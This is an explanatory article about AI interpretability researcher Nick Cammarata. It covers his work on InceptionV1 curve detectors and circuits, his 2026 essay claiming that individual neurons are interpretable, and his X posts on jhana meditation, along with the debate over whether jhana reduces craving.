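# Nick Cammarata's X account: interpretability, meditation and AI

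## Nick Cammarata and the @nickcammarata account

Nick Cammarata is an AI researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, the programs behind today's image recognisers and chatbots. He works at Goodfire, an AI startup, and previously worked at OpenAI on the Clarity team, which Chris Olah led. He posts about neural networks, meditation and psychology on X (formerly Twitter) as @nickcammarata. The account had 94,300 followers in June 2026, according to Digg, a news site that keeps profiles of X accounts.

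### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network learns its rules in training, which adjusts millions of numbers until the network gives good answers. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, the engineers end up with a working program but no account of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and activity, what computation it performs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), quotes a passage in which Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

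The smallest part is the neuron. It takes in numbers from neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. In InceptionV1, the image classification network that Olah's team studied, the neuron then outputs the sum if it is above zero, and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets.

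In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that the neural network InceptionV1 detects cars by combining neurons that detect parts such as wheels and windows. In an example with invented numbers, a photograph of a car makes a wheel neuron output 3, a window neuron 2 and a fur neuron 0. A car neuron in the next layer multiplies these outputs by weights of 1, 0.5 and −2 and adds the results. The sum is 4, so the car neuron fires. For a photograph of a dog, with no wheels or windows and a fur output of 3, the sum is −6 and the car neuron outputs nothing. Wheels, windows, fur and cars are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. The four features and the three weights between them make a circuit. Once a researcher knows what the earlier neurons respond to, they can tell from the weights that the network treats wheels as evidence for a car and fur as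 evidence against one.

Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, though they often found it most convenient to talk about single neurons. Cammarata has since changed his mind about whether single neurons are the right unit.

### From OpenAI to Goodfire

The online journal Distill published *Zoom In* on March 10, 2020. Cammarata is the second of its six authors, all of whom listed OpenAI as their affiliation. The article opened the Circuits thread, a series on the inner workings of InceptionV1. Cammarata later co-wrote the series' studies of curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. Cammarata and Olah were working together before the series began. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata recalls finding one of the circuits in the series with Olah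 in 2019. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, names Olah as one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme for opening the "black box", though he admits that his account of the history is influenced by what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cammarata also co-wrote two later OpenAI papers. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Goh, Cammarata, Voss and colleagues, also published in Distill, described neurons that respond to one subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues, studied a text model and automated the interpretation. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short explanation of what activated the neuron. A model then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone,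 and explanations that led to closer predictions scored higher. As the developer Simon Willison pointed out, the neurons belonged to GPT-2, by then a much older model.

Cammarata describes the 2023 project as one he started at OpenAI. This fits the account of his colleague William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and posts on the Alignment Forum as william s. Saunders recalls refining "an idea from Nick Cammarata" into a method for having language models explain features. The results were discouraging at the time, with about 1.7% of neurons found interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

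It is less clear when Cammarata left OpenAI. The 2020 article lists the company as his affiliation, and the 2023 paper is the last dated work that links him to it. He signed his October 2026 essay with Goodfire as his affiliation, and in November The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* called him "a onetime OpenAI researcher". He therefore left sometime between the 2023 paper and the 2026 essay. Meanwhile, the field had grown well beyond one team. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and many smaller groups.

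### The account and its followers

In June 2026, the bio on Digg's profile page for the account read "neural network biologist, meditation, jhana brother". The first phrase goes back to *Zoom In*, which likened the study of single neurons to the first look at cells through a microscope. A jhana is one of a series of states of meditative absorption that Buddhist texts describe.

Digg ranks the account in its lists for AI and for technology. It highlights several of the account's followers, including Olah, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Jan Leike, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. A follow is weak evidence of attention, but The Information reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

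An audience of this kind matters more on X than elsewhere, because AI researchers do much of their talking there. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) gives the example of "vibe coding", a term Karpathy coined in a 2025 post and companies then adopted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opened an account in July 2026, and researchers at Chinese labs use the site to reach readers abroad.

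Digg also sorted 200 of the account's recent posts by topic. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were the largest topic at 33.8%, while mechanistic interpretability, Cammarata's own research field, made up 16%. Five topics related to consciousness, joy and meditation made up about 49%. So roughly half of what he posted in mid-2026 was about AI.

These shares are rough. Software assigns the labels, and it can group a joke about coding agents with an argument about them. The sample is also small enough that, even if the 200 posts were chosen at random, the share for agents could be off by six or seven percentage points in either direction. They were instead the most recent posts, so one busy week on one subject shifts the totals. In addition, 33.8% of 200 is 67.6 posts, so either the sample was not exactly 200 or Digg's shares are not a simple count. The sample also predates the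 October 2026 essay, which brought Cammarata more attention for interpretability than anything he had published in years.

### The 2026 argument about neurons

That essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is the fullest recent statement of Cammarata's views on interpretability. It is about 26,000 words long, and he describes it in the subtitle as a working hypothesis. In it, he takes back a good part of what he and Olah's team wrote in 2020.

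The earlier view began when Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic, and saw them as a serious obstacle because if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can tell apart. They explained these neurons by superposition, in which a network has more features than neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons and unrelated features share neurons. On that view, a researcher can learn little from a single neuron. Much of the field therefore began to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the first with its features separated, and studied the second model instead.

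Cammarata now holds that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence. The clearest example is the cat-and-car neuron, which the team wrote in 2020 was not responding to anything cats and cars have in common. In 2026 Cammarata said that it responds to a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. The other piece of evidence was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later layers to read. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

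Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1, where almost no neuron in the last layer had been interpretable. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted for other reasons, and now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is the most telling of his experiments because, under superposition, a network with too few neurons should mix unrelated concepts more. He reports that the small versions did not. Their neurons covered broader concepts, so that one neuron stood for many kinds of car, and in larger versions that neuron split into several more specific ones.

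The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Neurons in these models can have positive or negative outputs, and the two signs, which Cammarata calls "neuron poles", may do different jobs. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent muddle to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". The neuron would seem polysemantic only to someone who hadn't seen how it developed.

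The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and different measures. Cammarata warns that the newer figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activity and on what the rater accepts as one thing. He writes that he included it because early readers felt lost without a rough figure.

According to this argument, if neurons can be interpreted as they are, researchers can skip the second model and have large numbers of AI agents study the network directly, tracing circuits and testing explanations by experiment.

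One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected to the impression it gives the public, because he estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found it interesting, but it did not change his view of the field much. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

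The disagreement seems to lie in that last point. In November 2026 Curt Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata's released a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they kept only the most active neurons in a Qwen model and set the rest to zero. With 320 of 4,096 neurons left in the parts of the network they tested, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grows about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, since the test counts active neurons without examining what they do. But it suggests that explaining a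 model's output may take a very long account even if its individual parts are legible. All of these tests used open models, and testingthewaters remarks that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' own models.

### How to read the posts today

The fullest record of the account is on X, where anyone who logs in can search it by date and keyword. Thread archives such as Thread Reader keep copies of longer threads, usually because a reader requested them. Other posts survive as quotations. For example, an article in the magazine Asterisk on how jhana practice spread quotes phrases from the 2021 posts on jhana, including "clean joy" and "freest of free lunches".

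People save and quote the posts that struck them, so a collection built from archives and articles favours vivid and widely shared posts. Someone who knew the account only from Asterisk would think it was mainly about meditation, but agents were the largest single topic in Digg's sample. Quotations also leave out the post Cammarata was answering, and often the tone is lost as a result. Because the posts are short, a half-serious remark looks much like a considered claim when an article quotes it alone.

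The archives of Cammarata's posts are too incomplete to show how often he wrote about a subject or when he began to. They also can't show how readers in general responded, because a saved copy keeps few of the replies. They are a poor guide to whether he changed his mind, because a correction usually spreads less widely than the post it corrects. Deleted posts may leave no trace, so a subject's absence from the archives is no evidence that he never raised it.

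## How the curve detector research worked

When Cammarata and his colleagues began studying curve detectors, AI researchers disagreed about whether single neurons track meaningful properties of images. Some almost took for granted that they do, and several papers had reported neurons that seemed to detect eyes, heads or cars. Others suspected that these reports misread the neurons, and that image networks rely mostly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to notice. Olah (2020) listed four sceptical papers from 2017 to 2019 in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. He found the disagreement unsurprising because machine learning had no tradition of evaluating such claims.

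Photographs alone can't establish what a neuron detects. If a neuron fires for pictures of dogs' heads, it may be detecting the head, the snout, or a texture of fur found only on heads, since all three appear together in real dogs.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues turned their side of the dispute into three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and researchers can study them rigorously.
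- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They called this universality.

The third claim had the least evidence. The team had seen curve detectors in four networks of different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They had also seen some of the same simple features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal because they hadn't yet compared the features or their circuits closely. If features recur across models, researchers could catalogue them once, in a kind of periodic table, instead of starting again with every new model.

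### Testing the neurons

Curves made a good test case. Most researchers accepted that networks detect edges, many doubted that they detect heads or cars, and curves fall somewhere between. Curves are also easy to draw, so a researcher can control the test images. The neurons that detect them are close enough to the input that a researcher can trace every connection back to the pixels. The team concentrated on ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each fires most strongly at a different angle, called its preferred orientation.

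The team's first article on these neurons came out in Distill in 2020, with Cammarata as lead author. The team tried to show that curves themselves make the neurons fire, that many kinds of curve do so, that the neurons have no secondary function, and that together they detect curves in every orientation.

One test, feature visualization, starts from a meaningless image and changes the pixels step by step to raise a neuron's output. The result was always a picture of curves, even when the team set the procedure to favor varied pictures, which should have exposed any other stimulus that excited the neuron about as much. Because the procedure adds only what raises the output, the test rules out the possibility that the neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs. But it shows only what makes the neuron fire most strongly, and the neuron could still fire weakly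 for something quite different.

To see the weaker responses, the team ran one neuron, 3b:379, on ImageNet and sorted the images by its weighted sum, before the step that sets negative values to zero. The average sum was about −200, and the neuron fired in 11% of cases. The highest values came from curves like those in the optimised pictures. Weakly positive values came from curves that were too flat or slightly off the preferred angle, and values near zero came mostly from straight lines. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

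Many of the top images showed clocks, so 3b:379 might have been a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied the output of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight, which gives that neuron's exact contribution to the sum. They then drew the patterns that the contributing neurons respond to, and the drawings showed curves.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 of the images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing a different way, and images with no curve. When the neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a curve. He struggled with faint curves because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of pictures. The drawings later showed subtle curves in some images where he had found none.

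Strong firing is so rare that, judging by the hand labels, most of the images Cammarata would have called curves seemed to make the neuron fire weakly or not at all. The team thought labelling errors were partly responsible, so it didn't report what share of all curves the neuron detects. Instead, it weighted each level of output by its size as well as its frequency. To use invented numbers, an output of 500 that occurs once in a thousand images would count as much as an output of 5 that occurs once in ten. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. This is plausible, given the curves that Cammarata had missed, but the 55% figure alone doesn't rule out a minor second function.

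The team next rotated photographs that activated one neuron and recorded the responses of every neuron in the family. As one neuron's output fell, its neighbour's rose, so the neurons detect rotated versions of the same curve.

Photographs aren't labelled with the radius and angle of their curves, so the team drew artificial curves and varied both. The best drawings pushed a neuron's output up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii but a much narrower range of angles. Colour made little difference, which rules out the possibility that they were detecting a colour or texture that tends to surround curves. Straight edges, which are in effect curves of infinite radius, also excited the neurons a little, so the neurons might have been responding to any shape at the right angle. To test this, the team drew sharp corners and rounded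 them off in stages. The neurons fired more strongly as the corners became rounder.

The drawings also exposed a weakness, because changes in angle or radius that a person could barely see moved the output by several standard deviations. The ten neurons leave gaps in their coverage of the circle, two of them large. The team partly attributed the gaps to "double curve" neurons, which respond at two angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors in the gaps. Some curve detectors therefore exist only as combinations of neurons, and a researcher who looks at one neuron at a time will miss them.

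### How the network builds a curve

These tests compare a neuron's inputs with its outputs but don't examine how it computes them. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) used the network's weights to work out how the neurons detect curves. The first layer detects edges with small striped filters. The next layers combine the edges into rough lines, and then into cleaner lines and small curves. The neurons in mixed3b combine these into full curves. The circuit has about 50,000 weights.

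InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. The connection from one early curve detector to one later detector is therefore a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace out the curve. The later neuron adds up evidence for short stretches of curve at each point along the arc. An early detector with the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same arc, so it counts as evidence against the curve.

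A toy example, with invented numbers and only one position, shows the arithmetic. Suppose a curve detector takes input from three earlier units. The unit that responds to the detector's own direction has a weight of +2, the unit for a perpendicular direction has a weight of 0, and the unit for the opposite direction has a weight of −2. For a well-aligned curve, the three units output 1, 0.2 and 0:

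(2 × 1) + (0 × 0.2) + (−2 × 0) = 2

The detector fires. For a curve facing the opposite way, the units output 0, 0.2 and 1:

(2 × 0) + (0 × 0.2) + (−2 × 1) = −2

The sum is negative, so the neuron outputs 0. A second detector for the opposite direction needs the same three weights in reverse order, and it outputs 0 for the first curve and 2 for the second.

The real weights follow the same pattern. From one detector in the family to the next, the grid of weights rotates along with the preferred orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described this symmetry with a definition from group theory:

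f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the image, g is a rotation, and f gives the outputs of the ten curve detectors. The equation means that rotating the image has the same effect as shifting each output to the next detector. This holds only approximately, and the team chose four detectors at right angles to one another as its clearest example because their weights were unusually clean. Still, the symmetry saves a lot of work, because anyone who understands one detector largely understands the other nine. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah estimated that such symmetries simplify early vision circuits by a factor of up to 50.

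The symmetry also allowed a modest test of universality. Olah and colleagues trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, forcing half its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned its own curve detectors and counterparts of several other neuron families in InceptionV1.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

If the team had read the weights correctly, it should have been able to write them from scratch. Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. He avoided looking at the trained network during his first attempt, which made him less likely to copy its weights by accident. On artificial curves, the handmade neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of angles and radii, but they didn't handle colour and handled texture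 less well.

A harder test is to put the handmade neurons into the network and see whether the network still works. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a November 2021 post, summarizes the team's preliminary attempt. Setting the curve neurons to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and substituting the handmade neurons restored half of the lost accuracy.

The post's author found this the most exciting part of the Circuits series, but had doubts about the number. The sample was small, so noise could account for some of the effect. Recovering half may also be easier than it sounds, because the rest of the network learned to work with signals from the curve neurons. Silencing them may do far more harm than never having had them, and even a crude substitute might then undo half of that harm. A handmade circuit that matched the original would be much stronger evidence, and the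 author thought this was achievable, since the team had put little effort into the experiment and had worked in greyscale.

In *200 COP in MI* (2023), a list of open problems, Nanda slightly overstated the result when he wrote that the hand-coded neurons "(mostly) recover the original performance". They recovered half of a 3.3% loss, which shows that the team had understood something real about the circuit but had left a good deal out.

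According to the contribution statements, Olah noticed in mid-2018 that the curve neurons formed a family, built early versions of several experiments, and first worked out how lines and edges combine into curves. Cammarata did much of the detailed investigation that followed. He designed the circular charts that show a whole family's responses at once, and he proposed drawing the contributions behind each labelled image, which revealed the missed curves. For *Curve Circuits* he studied the line detectors and the other families in the early layers, and he extended Olah's handmade network for publication. The two wrote both articles together, with help from colleagues. *Zoom In* also credits Cammarata with extending the research to much larger and deeper circuits and connecting it to systems biology.

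### The main objections and later research

The work was slow. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on it. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 out of 10,000 InceptionV1 neurons quite well, and in 2021 his estimate was still about 30%. The curve circuit was the largest that anyone had reverse engineered at the time, but it was many orders of magnitude smaller than a language model.

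The team replied that they had spent most of those months on detail. They had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and an optimised picture plus a page of example images will usually show what a neuron mainly does. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* adds that if people can learn to do the work well, software can probably repeat their steps cheaply. Cammarata later worked on this kind of automation, first using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons and then proposing in 2026 that AI agents trace circuits. But a quick look at a neuron can miss a rare second function, which the team took great trouble to test for, so results from faster methods don't automatically deserve the same confidence.

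Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, pose a deeper problem. Olah gave the example of an auditor looking for bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, the auditor can draw a conclusion. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites a neuron for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the connection is hard to interpret. The curve detectors avoid this problem, so they may have been among the easiest neurons in the network to explain.

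In 2020 the team hoped either to separate mixed neurons into pure features or to train networks that don't form mixed neurons. Gorton made some progress on separation, since the sparse autoencoders also split some of InceptionV1's mixed neurons into parts with fewer meanings. Cammarata now thinks that most such neurons have one main function. The missing curve detectors count slightly against that view, because Gorton found them in the family that Cammarata had studied most closely, and only by looking at combinations of neurons.

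In his 2023 post, Nanda listed ways that InceptionV1, a vision network, differs from a language model. It takes in continuous pixel values instead of separate words, classifies images instead of producing text, and has no attention heads, which move information from one word to another in a language model. He expected at least some insights from vision networks to carry over to language models, but thought that, other things being equal, new effort should go to language models.

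OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) is the closest successor in a language model. OpenAI's researchers trained small models while forcing most weights to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could do a particular task. One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit used two neurons to detect the opening mark and tell single from double, and one attention step to copy the answer to the end. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

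This result is cleaner than the half recovery of 2021, but the task was much simpler and the network was built to be easier to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that its sparse models are far smaller than the leading models and that large parts of the sparse models remain unexplained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from the same project, includes only preliminary results on ordinary models and presents training a fully interpretable model of moderate size as the main hope.

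In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether they should still aim for a full explanation. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that year that the field's methods needed conceptual and practical improvements. Nanda had earlier credited the image research with helping to convince him that reverse engineering a network was possible. In 2025 he moved away from full reverse engineering as a goal, in favour of partial methods that help with practical safety problems.

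*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by one of the researchers behind the sparse circuits, defends the original aim. The researcher argues that someone who knows why a safety method works can better judge when it will stop working, and that two explanations of a model's behaviour may be impossible to tell apart from the outside. The researcher also admits that existing techniques score zero on the strictest tests the field can devise. One commenter thought the aim was unattainable because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter added that even a single answer about a model can be trusted only if nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it.

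*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (October 2026) gives that worry some support. It tested circuits from CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. When the researchers kept only the circuit and disabled everything else, it did about as badly as a random set of features of the same size. When they restored the most active 3 to 4% of the other features, the circuit's output almost completely recovered, while the random set's never did, however many features they added. The circuit was therefore necessary for the result, but it also needed features that the researchers' explanation had left out.

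## The posts on jhana meditation

In 2021, the year *Curve Circuits* came out, Cammarata began posting about the jhanas, a series of eight meditative states. Modern practitioners mostly work on the first four, which are pleasant. In the later ones, people report losing the sense of having a body and, eventually, nearly all perception.

*The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* (Dennison, 2019) lists the traditional qualities of each of the first four jhanas. The table shows them next to the short descriptions in Asterisk.

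| Jhana | How it feels | Traditional qualities |
|---|---|---|
| First | Euphoria | Placing attention, sustaining attention, energized joy, happiness, one-pointedness |
| Second | Joy | Energized joy, happiness, one-pointedness |
| Third | Contentment | Happiness, one-pointedness |
| Fourth | Peacefulness | One-pointedness, equanimity |

The meditator first stops needing effort to pay attention, then the excitement fades, and in the fourth jhana happiness gives way to a steady calm. Sasha Chapin, a writer who took some instruction from Cammarata, describes the fourth jhana as more restful than pleasurable in *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas*.

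In the tradition Dennison studied, meditators start by making their breaths longer or shorter than normal and counting them. When their attention wanders, they bring it back. Later they stop counting, follow the breath through the body, and rest their attention on one spot, usually the tip of the nose. Attention then moves to an inner sign, which some people experience as light and others as touch or silence. This often takes years.

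A newer method starts from a pleasant feeling. Nadia Asparouhova, who wrote the Asterisk article, gives instructions for it in *How to do the jhanas* (2024). She relaxes, thinks of someone or something that brings uncomplicated joy, and then attends to the joy instead of its cause. Enjoying the joy makes it grow, and at some point it turns into euphoria, which is the first jhana. To reach the second, she just stays with the feeling until it changes.

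Teachers disagree about whether this is the same thing. The *Visuddhimagga*, a fifth-century manual, says only one person in a hundred or a thousand can manage each step. The practice had nearly died out by the tenth century. In the 1950s, a reform movement in South and Southeast Asia promoted insight meditation and treated jhana as unnecessary. The German nun Ayya Khema began teaching jhana again in the 1980s. She relied on the suttas, which are older scriptures, and thought even the first jhana was worth having. Leigh Brasington and other teachers followed her in focusing on the lighter states.

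The dispute is partly over which text sets the standard and partly over how deep the absorption must be. Nintil's *A jhourney in Costa Rica*, an account of a retreat, distinguishes light jhanas from ones so deep that nothing else remains in awareness, and places the writer's experience at the light end. Two people can therefore both report a first jhana after quite different experiences, which complicates all the evidence below.

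### What Cammarata claimed

Cammarata heard of the jhanas through the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness. He tried for several years before reaching the first one in the summer of 2021. Bajekal (2024) reports in *My Week at the Buzzy Meditation Retreat That Promises Bliss on Demand* that he had practiced alone for around 1,000 hours by then. He told her he was shocked that he could turn on joy in ten seconds and have it last for hours, and that nobody talked about it. His 2021 posts described "a sensory overload of pleasure and serenity" that is free and open to anyone who learns the technique.

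In replies to other users on October 19, 2022, he went further, writing that "happiness buttons are real" and that a person can press them at any time with almost no bad effects. He also wrote that jhana had reduced his craving for pleasure. He said he didn't do it much and usually forgot that he could. This puzzled him too, and he asked why it hadn't caused an addiction.

His best explanation was an analogy with thirst. A very thirsty person will do anything for water, but for someone who is barely thirsty, water is just nice to have. Before jhana he was always "thirsty" for feeling good, and afterwards much less so.

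### Alexander's argument about wanting and liking

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, quoted these replies that month on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pleasure normally reinforces, meaning that people repeat what felt good.
2. Cammarata and others report that jhana is among the most pleasant experiences there are, and that a skilled meditator can have it on demand at no cost.
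3. They should therefore do it constantly, as addicts do.
4. Cammarata instead keeps a normal job and social life and often forgets that jhana is an option.
5. Jhana therefore seems to be extremely pleasant while reinforcing very little, or not at all.

Psychologists distinguish wanting something, the drive to seek it, from liking it, the enjoyment of having it. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can crave something they no longer enjoy. Jhana would be an extreme case of the opposite, enjoyment without craving, and Alexander didn't think normal models of reward explained it well. To show how odd this is, he asked readers to imagine a town with endless free food, shows and friends, and to say how far away it would have to be before they went less than once a week.

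One commenter, Paul T, suggested that the brain stops responding to a reward it can fully predict. The standard model of reward learning makes this precise:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The value is how good the person expects the activity to be, the term in brackets is the surprise, and α sets how fast the person learns. Suppose jhana is worth 10 and α is 0.5. The expected value rises from 0 to 5, then to 7.5 and 8.75, while the surprise shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5. After enough sessions almost no surprise is left, but the expected value is close to 10, so the model still predicts the person will choose jhana over an evening worth 4. Lack of surprise could explain why jhana stops being exciting, but not why anyone would forget about it.

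Stephen Zerfas, who co-founded the retreat company Jhourney, offered another explanation for why jhana isn't addictive. A neuroscientist colleague had told him that drugs are more addictive when they raise dopamine quickly, so he concluded that jhana must raise it slowly. Nobody had measured this, and he inferred it from the same lack of addiction he was trying to explain.

The thirst analogy suggests a simpler answer that differs slightly from Alexander's. Someone who has drunk enough water both wants it less and enjoys it less. If jhana works the same way, wanting and liking decline together and the puzzle mostly goes away. Alexander's reading requires the pleasure to stay intense while the desire for it disappears. Several later reports fit the thirst analogy better. Chapin got bored after a couple of months, and Asparouhova found the first jhana cloying within two days.

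A commenter called Dekans gave the usual Buddhist answer, that a meditator has to quiet sensory desire to enter jhana, so reduced craving is partly a condition of the state and not only a result of it. This is hard to rule out in Cammarata's case because he had done a great deal of other meditation by 2021, and any of it might have reduced his cravings.

### Whether to believe the reports

Alexander collected the responses in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas*. He counted 21 commenters who said they had experienced jhana and 7 who were fairly sure that it wasn't real as described. The doubters argued that nobody else can check a report of an inner state, and that people who make such reports gain attention or have something to sell. Others asked Cammarata for biometric data.

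Alexander replied that people accept reports of migraines on the same kind of evidence, because many apparently honest people describe them and nothing about them is implausible. He argued that claims of telepathy deserve more suspicion because telepathy would violate known physics, while a brain producing a lot of pleasure would not. He pointed to a rare form of epilepsy in which patients feel overwhelming bliss just before a seizure.

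This is a good defence of the claim that the states exist, but a weaker one of the claim about craving. A person with a migraine reports what they feel now, whereas someone who says that jhana reduced their cravings is comparing the present with a remembered past and making a claim about cause. Friends could check part of that claim by watching what the person does, but nobody seems to have done so systematically.

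The 21 reports are also weak evidence of what a typical meditator can expect. People who had tried and failed had less reason to comment, and a blog post based on one man's enthusiastic account probably drew others who felt the same. Still, some people who had reached jhana were lukewarm. Benjamin Todd wrote that several teachers had told him he'd been in the jhanas, but to him they felt "kinda nice". Willy Chertman thought he had reached the first one and found that career progress did more for his mood. Chapin could reliably reach the fifth, but said that jhana hadn't changed his desire for other pleasures. Cammarata may also be unusual, since he told Bajekal that he was probably happier than 99% of people before he started.

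Some doubters asked why everyone isn't doing jhana if it is so good. Alexander answered that he had tried meditation, got distracted and stopped, and that he never learned a foreign language for the same reason. This explains why few people start, but it doesn't answer his original question of why people who can enter jhana in seconds rarely bother.

### What the brain studies measured

The doubters were partly wrong about physical measurements, because a few existed. Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues scanned the brain of a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice for *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (2013). He held each state for about two minutes and tapped a finger to mark each change. The nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, became more active, while areas for movement, sight and hearing became less active. The reduced activity in those areas counts against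 the possibility that he was triggering the reward system by rocking slightly or picturing a happy memory.

But the scans leave out the first jhana, supposedly the most intense, because it made his head move. The nucleus accumbens was strongly active only in the second. By the third, its activity had fallen nearly to its resting level, although the third jhana is supposed to be about as joyful as the second. He also went through the states only once, in a fixed order, so a single distraction could have changed the result.

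Even in the second jhana the response was moderate, but the man compared the feeling to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he most wanted. Hagerty and colleagues suggested that a small signal feels strong when the rest of the brain is quiet. He may instead have overstated the feeling, and one scan isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The study can't test Alexander's argument either. Neuroscientists usually associate wanting with dopamine and liking with the brain's opioids, and the two systems are so close together in the nucleus accumbens that this kind of scan can't separate them. On addiction, the paper notes that meditators report that they need less effort over time and have no withdrawal when they stop. It also notes that activity in the nucleus accumbens fell below its resting level in the fifth jhana, which may indicate short-term tolerance.

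Dennison's 2019 study was larger. He placed electrodes on the scalps of 29 meditators with between 4 and more than 40 years of experience, and excluded two because of technical faults. In 25 he found bursts of rhythmic activity that looked a little like those of light sleep, and in 21 he found very slow, strong waves. He had no control group and didn't match the recordings to particular jhanas, because a pilot study had found no clear signature for each one.

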